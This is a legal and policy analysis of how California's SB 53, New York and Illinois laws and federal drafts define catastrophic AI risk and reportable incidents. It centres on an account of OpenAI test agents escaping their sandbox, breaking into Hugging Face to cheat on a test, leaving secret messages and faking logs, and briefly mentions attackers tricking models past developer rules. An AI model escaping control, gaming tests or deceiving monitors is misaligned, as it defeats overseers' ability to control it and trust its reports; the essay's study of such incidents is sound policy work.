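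The hospital attacks kill 60 people in total, but only six at a time. The June draft would count the deaths together because it has no single-incident condition. Under SB 53 and H.R. 9925, the result depends on whether the campaign is one incident or ten. California's drafting history supports counting ten incidents, because legislators deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier version of SB 53. But section 5 of the act requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". The state could reasonably argue that a law about mass harm should not depend on whether a model attacks ten hospitals in one night or over two months, but accepting that argument would require a court to restore words the legislature deleted. The state would have a much better case if one piece of malicious software had spread to all ten hospitals at once.

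A cyberattack that a person directs using malware a model helped build is probably the most plausible of the seven cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that several companies have already discovered people using their models for cyberattacks. Yet SB 53 and the June draft leave this case out, because a human supervises the attack and neither text lists cyber weapons. H.R. 9925 does list them, so the model's help in building the malware could be enough to meet its definition.

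California might try the control pathway instead if the attacker had tricked the model into ignoring its developer's rules. SB 53 covers a model that evades the control of its developer "or" its user, so a model that obeys an attacker has arguably evaded its developer's control. But a court would probably reject this reading, because it would cover a large share of ordinary misuse and leave the limits on the other two pathways with little effect.

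Suppose a model gives an attacker elementary help with a chemical weapon by pointing out a careless mistake in the attacker's notes. Both federal texts cover this help because nobody has published it, but under SB 53 it probably falls short of "expert-level", which Gluck calls "a relatively high standard". Dozens of easy corrections over several weeks, however, could together help the attacker as much as an experienced adviser would. A developer that tested its model one question at a time could miss this, so assessing whole conversations would be safer.

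The June draft was broader than SB 53 in several respects but apparently narrower on causation. Suppose a trained chemist is stuck on one step in preparing an attack, gets an expert answer from a model and attacks a month earlier than he otherwise would have. The answer probably "materially contributed" to the deaths, as SB 53 requires. The June draft covered only harm that occurs "as a result of" the model's conduct, and a developer could argue that the chemist would have killed the same people without the model's help. H.R. 9925 went back to California's wording, which makes that argument much weaker.

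In the medical case, a faulty update makes a chatbot recommend the wrong dose of a common drug, and 60 patients die in a day. A court might well treat the update as a single incident, but the case still falls outside the definition in all three texts because no pathway covers an unintentional error. A human who gave the same advice might be guilty of negligence, but not of murder or assault, and giving wrong advice does not by itself mean a model has evaded control. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", but under the definition a malfunction counts only if it leads to an escape from control, a cyberattack, a listed crime or help with a weapon.

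The fall in share prices would not count under SB 53 or H.R. 9925, which both exclude lost equity value. The June draft had no such exclusion, and shares are intangible property, so the $2 billion might have counted. The model's developer could reply that the shareholders still own the same shares, so they have neither lost property nor had it damaged. If the model had instead taken $1.1 billion from the company's accounts, the theft alone would qualify the case under all three texts.

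### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. Agents based on those models, one of them unreleased, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody appears to have told them to. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the test (Fortune, 2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, citing an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

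The intrusion was not a catastrophe under any of the three texts, but only because it did too little harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes "limited monetary harm and no physical injury", which is far below both severity thresholds. The agents' behavior did fit the pathways, because they carried out a cyberattack that no human directed and they evaded their developer's control.

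The incident also made the control pathway seem more plausible. The agents did not need to be sentient, or close to it, to escape OpenAI's control, although The New Republic had written that California and New York were worried about a model going "semi-sentient".

It is harder to say whether the intrusion was evidence of catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws, called the agents' behavior a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Arnold and Llerena, however, consider the incident "quite attenuated" from the mass injury or property damage that the state laws describe.

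Both views can be right. The intrusion showed that models can escape and attack an outside company without instructions, which makes a larger attack of the same kind easier to foresee. It provides much less evidence about how likely agents are to choose a target such as a hospital or a power grid, or how much damage they could do there. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, so the test is weak evidence about the products it sells and better evidence about internal testing, which the definition also covers through the words "development" and "use".

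Drawing on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, Arnold and Llerena list some of the missing facts that would help show whether the risk is "material", including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions put strong pressure on the agents to succeed by any means, and how much effort it took to stop them. A developer could fix an environment that was easy to escape and instructions that applied extreme pressure. If neither was present, the same thing could more easily happen elsewhere.

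SB 53 already requires large developers to consider this danger, because their frameworks must cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. After July, a developer could hardly justify a framework that ignored escapes during testing. But when developers send the state summaries of internal risk, they only have to cover assessments they have made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them, a company has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously.

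Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion is a separate question. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July. It covers four types of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.

State officials decided that the intrusion did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold".

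The evidence of deception has become stronger since July, when Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to finish the task. According to Mission Local, METR's investigators reported in late August that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like an attempt to subvert monitoring.

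California's exception for tests probably doesn't cover OpenAI's evaluation, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes evaluations of this kind. The exception covers only tests designed to bring out the deception in question, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill.

The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. A regulator could reasonably decide it either way. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, and some hid their activity, which is a serious sign of danger. But "demonstrates" sets a high standard, and a single intrusion that did little damage may not demonstrate an increased risk of more than 50 casualties. On the facts known by the end of August, the intrusion was arguably reportable, and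 Snow's answer is worth reconsidering. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation.

The result is clearer under the federal texts, because both make loss of control reportable even if it hurts nobody. Neither defines "loss of control," but OpenAI would have trouble claiming that it still controlled agents that had left their test environment and broken into another company. Under the June draft, the failure of that environment might also have counted as a failure of risk-mitigation measures. H.R. 9925 would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report the loss of control.

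Even if SB 53 had applied, the state would have learned little from the report, and the public almost nothing. SB 53 requires the same few facts as H.R. 9925, plus a short description. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, receives these reports confidentially, and the act exempts them from California's public records law. The office will publish only anonymized, combined information once a year. Most of what people know about the intrusion comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and investigators to whom OpenAI gave limited access.

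### Objections to the definition

Since July, critics have complained that the harm thresholds are too high to catch warning signs. Arnold and Llerena call them an "exceptionally high bar" for a basic, low-cost report, and point out that governments would want the information before mass harm occurs. Mission Local found that SB 53 also did not cover incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which models had entered other organizations' systems without permission. KQED observes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often such incidents happen at companies that don't disclose them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

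A spokesperson for the emergency office replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and the office would learn very little from reports of every phishing email. But the office didn't explain why the law shouldn't cover an incident like this one. The legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

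The critics are right about reporting but mostly wrong to blame the 50-person threshold. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, so even a threshold of one person would not have made it reportable. The definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't require developers to wait for 51 casualties before they plan for an attack. The better remedy is to change the list of reportable incidents, as H.R. 9925 does for loss of control and theft of model weights.

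Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. That could include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think loss of control and deception should be enough to require a report, but that the law should not depend on them because both are hard to prove. Their standard would be vague if enacted as written, so they would let an agency make rules about which events to include.

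In August OpenAI made a narrower proposal, asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It would define such an incident as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". This definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, but it would fit the invented hospital attacks poorly if the model shut down equipment without reading any patient records, because that would not compromise confidential information. Replacing "and" with "or" would help, but it would also cover many harmless probes.

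Other critics object to what the pathways leave out. Legislators have mostly made this point through their bills. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal included damage to civil liberties and the labor market in their definition of an adverse AI incident, and Utah's Doug Fiefia added a second definition for chatbots that harm children. The pathways also leave out the faulty medical advice, which is an accident, and the ten hospital attacks, in which the model spreads deliberate harm over time.

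The definition's defenders have a good argument for leaving out accidents. The California Assembly committee justified the pathways as dangers that older technologies do not pose in the same way, whereas doctors, drug labels and websites have long given bad medical advice. Families of the 60 patients could sue for negligence, and SB 53 would not prevent them. Adding every fatal error to the definition would turn a framework for extreme risks into a general product-safety plan. A separate law on medical AI could set rules that suit hospitals, without a 50-death threshold.

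The reply is much weaker for harm that a model spreads over time. Ten hospital attacks by one model involve the same kind of danger as a single attack that kills 60, and developers would use the same safeguards against both. California could fix this by restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" to the definition. That would be a smaller change than removing the single-incident condition, as the June draft did, and it would not make developers add up unrelated harms.

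A fixed number can also seem more precise than anyone's knowledge supports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related criticism of SB 1047's threshold for deciding which models the bill covered. Critics feared that a threshold nobody could update would eventually capture routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that Congress could lock in a standard that cannot keep up with the technology. It wants an agency to be able to adjust which models, developers and incidents the federal law covers.

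This criticism applies less well to a casualty threshold, because advances in computing can make a 10^26-operation threshold obsolete but don't change how serious 50 deaths are. Neither Carnegie's account nor the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal is about the casualty threshold.

A bigger source of false precision is the estimate of how likely an attack is. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a model will help someone carry out a chemical attack next year at one in 1,000. If an attack happens, she expects a 40 percent chance of 10 or fewer casualties, a 30 percent chance of 11 to 50, and a 30 percent chance of more than 50. The chance of an attack above the current threshold of 50 is then 3 in 10,000. Lowering the threshold to 10 would double it to 6 in 10,000. But her one-in-1,000 estimate is a guess about a rare event and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Choosing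 between a threshold of 10 or 50 would then matter less than deciding what probability counts as "material", a word none of the three texts defines.

Companies and some officials worry that a wider definition would burden developers and distract them from extreme risks. Shortly before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". The warning was about state regulation in general, not this definition, but in later testimony in Illinois the company also favored focusing on the worst potential harms. California's legislators had a similar concern, and in their findings they called for tracking serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

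The worry about focus is reasonable, because a safety team that had to write protocols for medical errors, petty fraud and nerve agents in the same document might give nerve agents less attention. The argument about cost depends on what the law requires developers to do. Arnold and Llerena suggest broad categories for simple reports and narrow ones for more onerous disclosures. They would also let companies combine and anonymize reports of less urgent events and send them periodically, so that engineers dealing with an escape would not have to stop to fill in a long form.

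OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 suggests that it could accept a wider duty to watch for incidents. It has less reason to accept a wider definition of catastrophic risk in H.R. 9925, where that definition determines when the Secretary of Commerce can halt a model. The bill already separates reporting from halting to some extent, because a loss of control is reportable even if it causes no harm, while orders to stop a model are reserved for imminent catastrophic risks.

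## Whether a de facto national definition exists

No federal statute defines catastrophic risk from AI, because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any of its rivals. Companies, law firms and officials nonetheless say that California, New York and Illinois have created a national standard, or are close to creating one, by passing similar laws. They usually mean the whole set of duties in those laws. The narrower claim, that the country has a de facto national definition of catastrophic risk, could mean any of four things:

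- several states' statutes define the term in the same words;
- the definition binds the same companies, wherever they have their headquarters;
- those companies build their safety practices on the definition;
- a court or regulator has given the definition one authoritative interpretation.

The statutes share their wording, and they probably bind nearly every American company that makes frontier models. The evidence that companies build their practices on the definition is much weaker, and nobody appears to have interpreted it authoritatively.

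### Claims of a national standard

OpenAI, which endorsed Illinois's SB 315, wrote that the three states "are beginning to create a de facto national framework", according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a Crowell & Moring alert republished by Mondaq. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that states passing laws that mirror one another "can create a de facto national standard" step by step. He calls this "reverse federalism".

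The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes that the three states have already "effectively created a national compliance standard". Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, agrees, reasoning that developers of advanced models will operate them in those states as well as nationwide. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) writes only that the states' requirements "could" establish such a standard. In September 2026, Governor Newsom said both that California had "already built a national model" and that its policy "should be the national baseline", according to Business Today's *Panic button*.

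OpenAI has an interest in the claim. OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and said they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that in June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would codify the three states' approach. Congress would find it easier to adopt a single rule and displace state laws if the states already agreed on one. OpenAI's interest is a reason to check the claim against the statutes and the companies' own documents.

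The argument that a de facto national definition exists has three premises. Three large states, home to about a fifth of Americans, use the same text. Their laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states. Few companies make frontier models, so the three laws cover almost all of them. If these premises are true, the companies most able to contribute to a catastrophe are already subject to one definition, wherever their customers live.

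That conclusion is about legal obligation. It implies a common practice only if companies also use the statutory definition when they test models and decide whether to release them. None of the premises concerns how courts or officials interpret the definition.

### The same words in three statutes

California, Illinois and New York have nearly the same definition of catastrophic AI risk. Illinois copied California's almost word for word, and New York replaced its own with California's. But only California's law is in force until January 1, 2027.

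Three is also a small share of the states that legislate on AI, most of which have not endorsed California's definition. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws enacted by 29 states that year by July 1. He found that states were shifting toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection, none of which requires a definition of mass harm.

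The definition is law in three states, and the other 47 have neither adopted nor rejected it. The bills that use other numbers, such as Michigan's, have not become law, so developers face no competing state definition of catastrophic risk. For a company, the effect is much the same as if every state used the definition.

Residents and officials of states without such a law are in a different position. Suppose an AI-assisted chemical attack killed 60 people in Houston. The developer would probably have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, but Texas has no similar law that would entitle it to the report or let its attorney general seek penalties if the developer failed to file one. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through an existing financial-regulatory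 platform, which would give Texas some of the information but no enforcement powers.

### A shared framework is not a shared definition

Most people who claim that a national standard exists are not talking about the definition. Lehane, for example, says states should align on "core elements", which he lists as a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He does not mention the definition's severity threshold or pathways. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* is an exception, because it lists "nearly identical definitions" among the features the three laws share.

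Two think tank comparisons also find that the laws agree mainly on duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which John Bailey published in October, begins its key points by describing the three laws as oversight built around "transparency, safety frameworks, and incident reporting". This description supports the claim that the laws share a regulatory model, but it does not address how they define harm.

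CSIS compared nine state, international and industry frameworks and found that they converge on how to govern frontier models but not on what to govern. It lists the definition of catastrophic risk as one of four areas where they diverge. At first sight, this is strong evidence against a national definition.

But much of that divergence comes from outside the three enacted laws. The European Union counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm, which the American texts treat differently or leave out. CSIS's range of 50 to 100 deaths for the American bills also includes older or unenacted wording, such as Michigan's. Its finding is good evidence that no international definition exists, but weak evidence against a shared American one, because the three current state definitions have the same threshold.

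California, New York and Illinois describe a catastrophic risk in the same words, but the duties that people call a national standard differ from state to state. Lehane counts independent audits as a core element of that standard, but only Illinois requires them. California's deadline for reporting incidents is also longer than New York's and Illinois's.

A federal law based on the common duties could still omit the common definition. OpenAI's blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" in its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability, but the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint never defines it. If Congress enacted the blueprint as written and displaced the state laws, a term with no settled meaning would replace a definition that three states share.

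### Whether the same companies are covered

Crowell & Moring's alert on Mondaq says "only a handful" of models were above the threshold of 10^26 operations in July 2026. The firm interprets the laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible in one of the three states, and concludes that they cover every major frontier developer in the world. New York's act supports that interpretation because it covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

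SB 53 would bind most leading AI companies even if no other state had copied it. Companies based in California, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, make most of the existing frontier systems, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). New York and Illinois mainly add enforcers and further duties. They also make the definition harder to remove, because a company would still face it in those two states if California repealed its law.

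The premise is weaker for developers abroad. A foreign company with no American office might put its model's weights online for anyone to download. The laws would arguably apply once people in Chicago used the model, but the Illinois attorney general could struggle to collect a penalty.

The number of companies may also grow. The same alert cites analysts who expect about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many could come from the same few developers. If dozens of smaller companies join them, the definition would cover more companies, but most of the new ones would have fewer obligations. They would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold and would not have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

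Some critics question whether the Constitution lets states regulate these companies at all. It gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even if Congress has done nothing. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risk crossing that line by imposing costs far beyond the state's borders that greatly outweigh the local benefits.

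They wrote before Newsom signed SB 53, and their argument is stronger against laws that dictate how to build a model than against laws that mostly require disclosure. The shared definition also weakens their argument, because a developer can assess the same risks once for all three states. Still, a court that accepted the argument could undo the laws' national reach, on which the claim of a de facto national definition depends. The Justice Department team that challenges state AI laws could bring such a case even if the companies preferred not to.

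### What companies do with the definition

SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks, which should show how far the definition shapes company practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the statutory definition alongside the company's own risk levels.

OpenAI presents the document as its framework under California's act and promises in it to manage catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA" (the act's abbreviation). The document also publicly summarizes what OpenAI does under the European Union's code of practice. To cover both, OpenAI groups California's catastrophic risks and Europe's "systemic risks" under the European term, then restates the definition in its own words.

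| | SB 53 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk, which includes catastrophic risk |
| Casualties | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 deaths, as one example of severe harm |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | $1 billion, as another example |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | CBRN attacks or accidents that a model enables |
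| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Includes help to human attackers |
| Evading control | Pathway | Part of "loss of control" |
| Manipulating public opinion | Not listed | Separate category |
| Scale of danger | None | Three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control |

OpenAI's restatement leaves out serious injuries. A chemical attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would meet California's threshold but not match OpenAI's example. The omission probably has little legal effect, because the framework introduces the example with "including" and elsewhere adopts the statutory definition by reference. But an employee who worked from the restatement alone could overlook such an attack.

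OpenAI's version is broader in other respects. It covers models that make large cyberattacks easier for human criminals, which SB 53 leaves out. It also covers election interference and other manipulation, although OpenAI describes its work on those risks as exploratory and has set no tiers for them.

The tiers probably matter more in daily work than the definition does. They describe what a model can do, without specifying a number of casualties. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. If testers found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, but only enough to hurt at most 30 people, the risk would fall below California's threshold but the model would still meet the second tier's description.

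OpenAI's 2021 baseline resembles SB 53's exclusion for public information. That exclusion does not cover information available only from other chatbots, and OpenAI's comparison has much the same effect because 2021 was before ChatGPT. The two texts can therefore lead to similar judgments about weapons, although they do not share a threshold.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework, it wrote that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI notes in the new document that the older one "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". It likewise classifies incidents under an internal plan with its own broader definitions, then checks whether the law requires a report.

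Crowell & Moring's alert overstates how strongly OpenAI's framework points to a national standard. The alert describes the framework as voluntary and expressly designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But a California statute requires such a framework, and the text names only California's act and the European rules. The text also states a goal of complying with "various frontier AI laws", so OpenAI may well use the framework in New York and Illinois too.

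One company's framework cannot establish a common practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But these policies are voluntary, and one developer first piloted this type of document in September 2023, two years before SB 53 became law. They are evidence that publishing a safety policy is common, not that companies have adopted California's definition. The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish under SB 53 would be better evidence, but they would have to do more than cite the statute to establish a common practice.

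Companies have also influenced legislators. CSIS observes that the state proposals that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Any resemblance between companies and statutes is partly due to legislators writing down what some companies were already doing. SB 53 also lets each developer set its own capability thresholds, so the drafters didn't intend the definition to produce identical decisions. Two companies could accept the same definition, test the same model and disagree about whether to release it.

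### Who decides what the words mean

No court or regulator appears to have published an interpretation of "catastrophic risk" under any of the three laws. The closest is an answer from Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office, who told legislators at an August hearing that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold for a reportable incident. His answer addressed only that event and did not explain what makes a risk "material" or when a series of attacks is a single incident.

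California's lawsuit against OpenAI may not settle these questions either. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, 2026, over the same intrusion. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the complaint rests mainly on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the public shares. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that both claims rest on "novel, untested legal arguments".

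Bonta can win on either ground without proving a risk to more than 50 people. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits illegal business practices, so the case could in principle include a breach of SB 53. Even then, the court might decide only whether OpenAI had misled the public.

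The laws' design partly explains the silence. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's act to federal securities law, because it requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge what companies disclose. Officials rarely have to decide whether a particular model poses a catastrophic risk. The question comes up only indirectly, for instance when a company's framework seems to omit a danger or a company fails to report an incident.

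Implementation is also at an early stage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, treats basic matters as choices California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Those choices could do more than a lawsuit would to clarify what the definition means in practice. For example, if the state told developers to explain how they judge whether a risk is material, they would at least all have to answer the same question.

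Even a definitive ruling on the definition would settle its meaning in only one state's law. California's Supreme Court decides what California's statute means, but a New York court could interpret the same wording in New York's statute differently. Federal courts would have to follow each state's interpretation of its own law. Judges often consider how other states have interpreted shared language, so the first careful decision would probably influence later ones.

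Private auditors may do more to unify the definition. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and an auditor will have to decide whether a framework covers every catastrophic risk it should. If one firm audits several large developers, it could apply the same reading of "foreseeable and material" to each. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security could issue nonbinding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. Companies might follow that guidance nationwide for convenience, although no other state would have to accept it.

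### How the three texts could drift apart

Each state enacted its own copy of the definition, so amending one state's law does not change the other two. The states also have different procedures for revising their laws.

California's yearly review of definitions covers "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk", even though the definition of catastrophic risk depends on what "frontier model" means. If the legislature followed a recommendation to lower the computing threshold for frontier models to 10^25 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could pose a catastrophic risk under California's law but not under New York's or Illinois's. The three definitions of catastrophic risk would still have the same wording.

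The office in New York's Department of Financial Services may recommend a different casualty threshold, but only the legislature can adopt one. The department could still explain terms such as "serious injury" or "material" in rules or guidance. In Illinois, a separate emergency agency would give any guidance. If the states clarified these vague terms separately, their practices could diverge while the statutes stayed identical.

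California is most likely to be the first state to depart from the shared definition. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, which the state released in November, would widen incident reporting and shorten its deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of the recommendations that article describes would change the 50-person threshold.

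The recommendations would also give more people a say in how to apply the definition. Newsom has already signed one law that creates a framework for independent verification organizations and another that sets up a registry of AI auditors, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed verification organizations would turn them into tests. A California standard for testing whether models help with biological weapons could then determine what that part of the definition means in practice for every company that sells models in the state.

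The most consequential proposal is an emergency power to halt a model. Officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If the legislature tied "catastrophic" to SB 53's definition, whether a company could keep running its product would depend partly on the 50-person threshold, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. Officials acting on a risk of losing human control might not need to estimate casualties. Neither New York nor Illinois gives its officials such a power.

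The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. A judge might then have to decide what "foreseeable and material" means in a case that affects a company's main product. Courts in New York and Illinois could still interpret the phrase differently.
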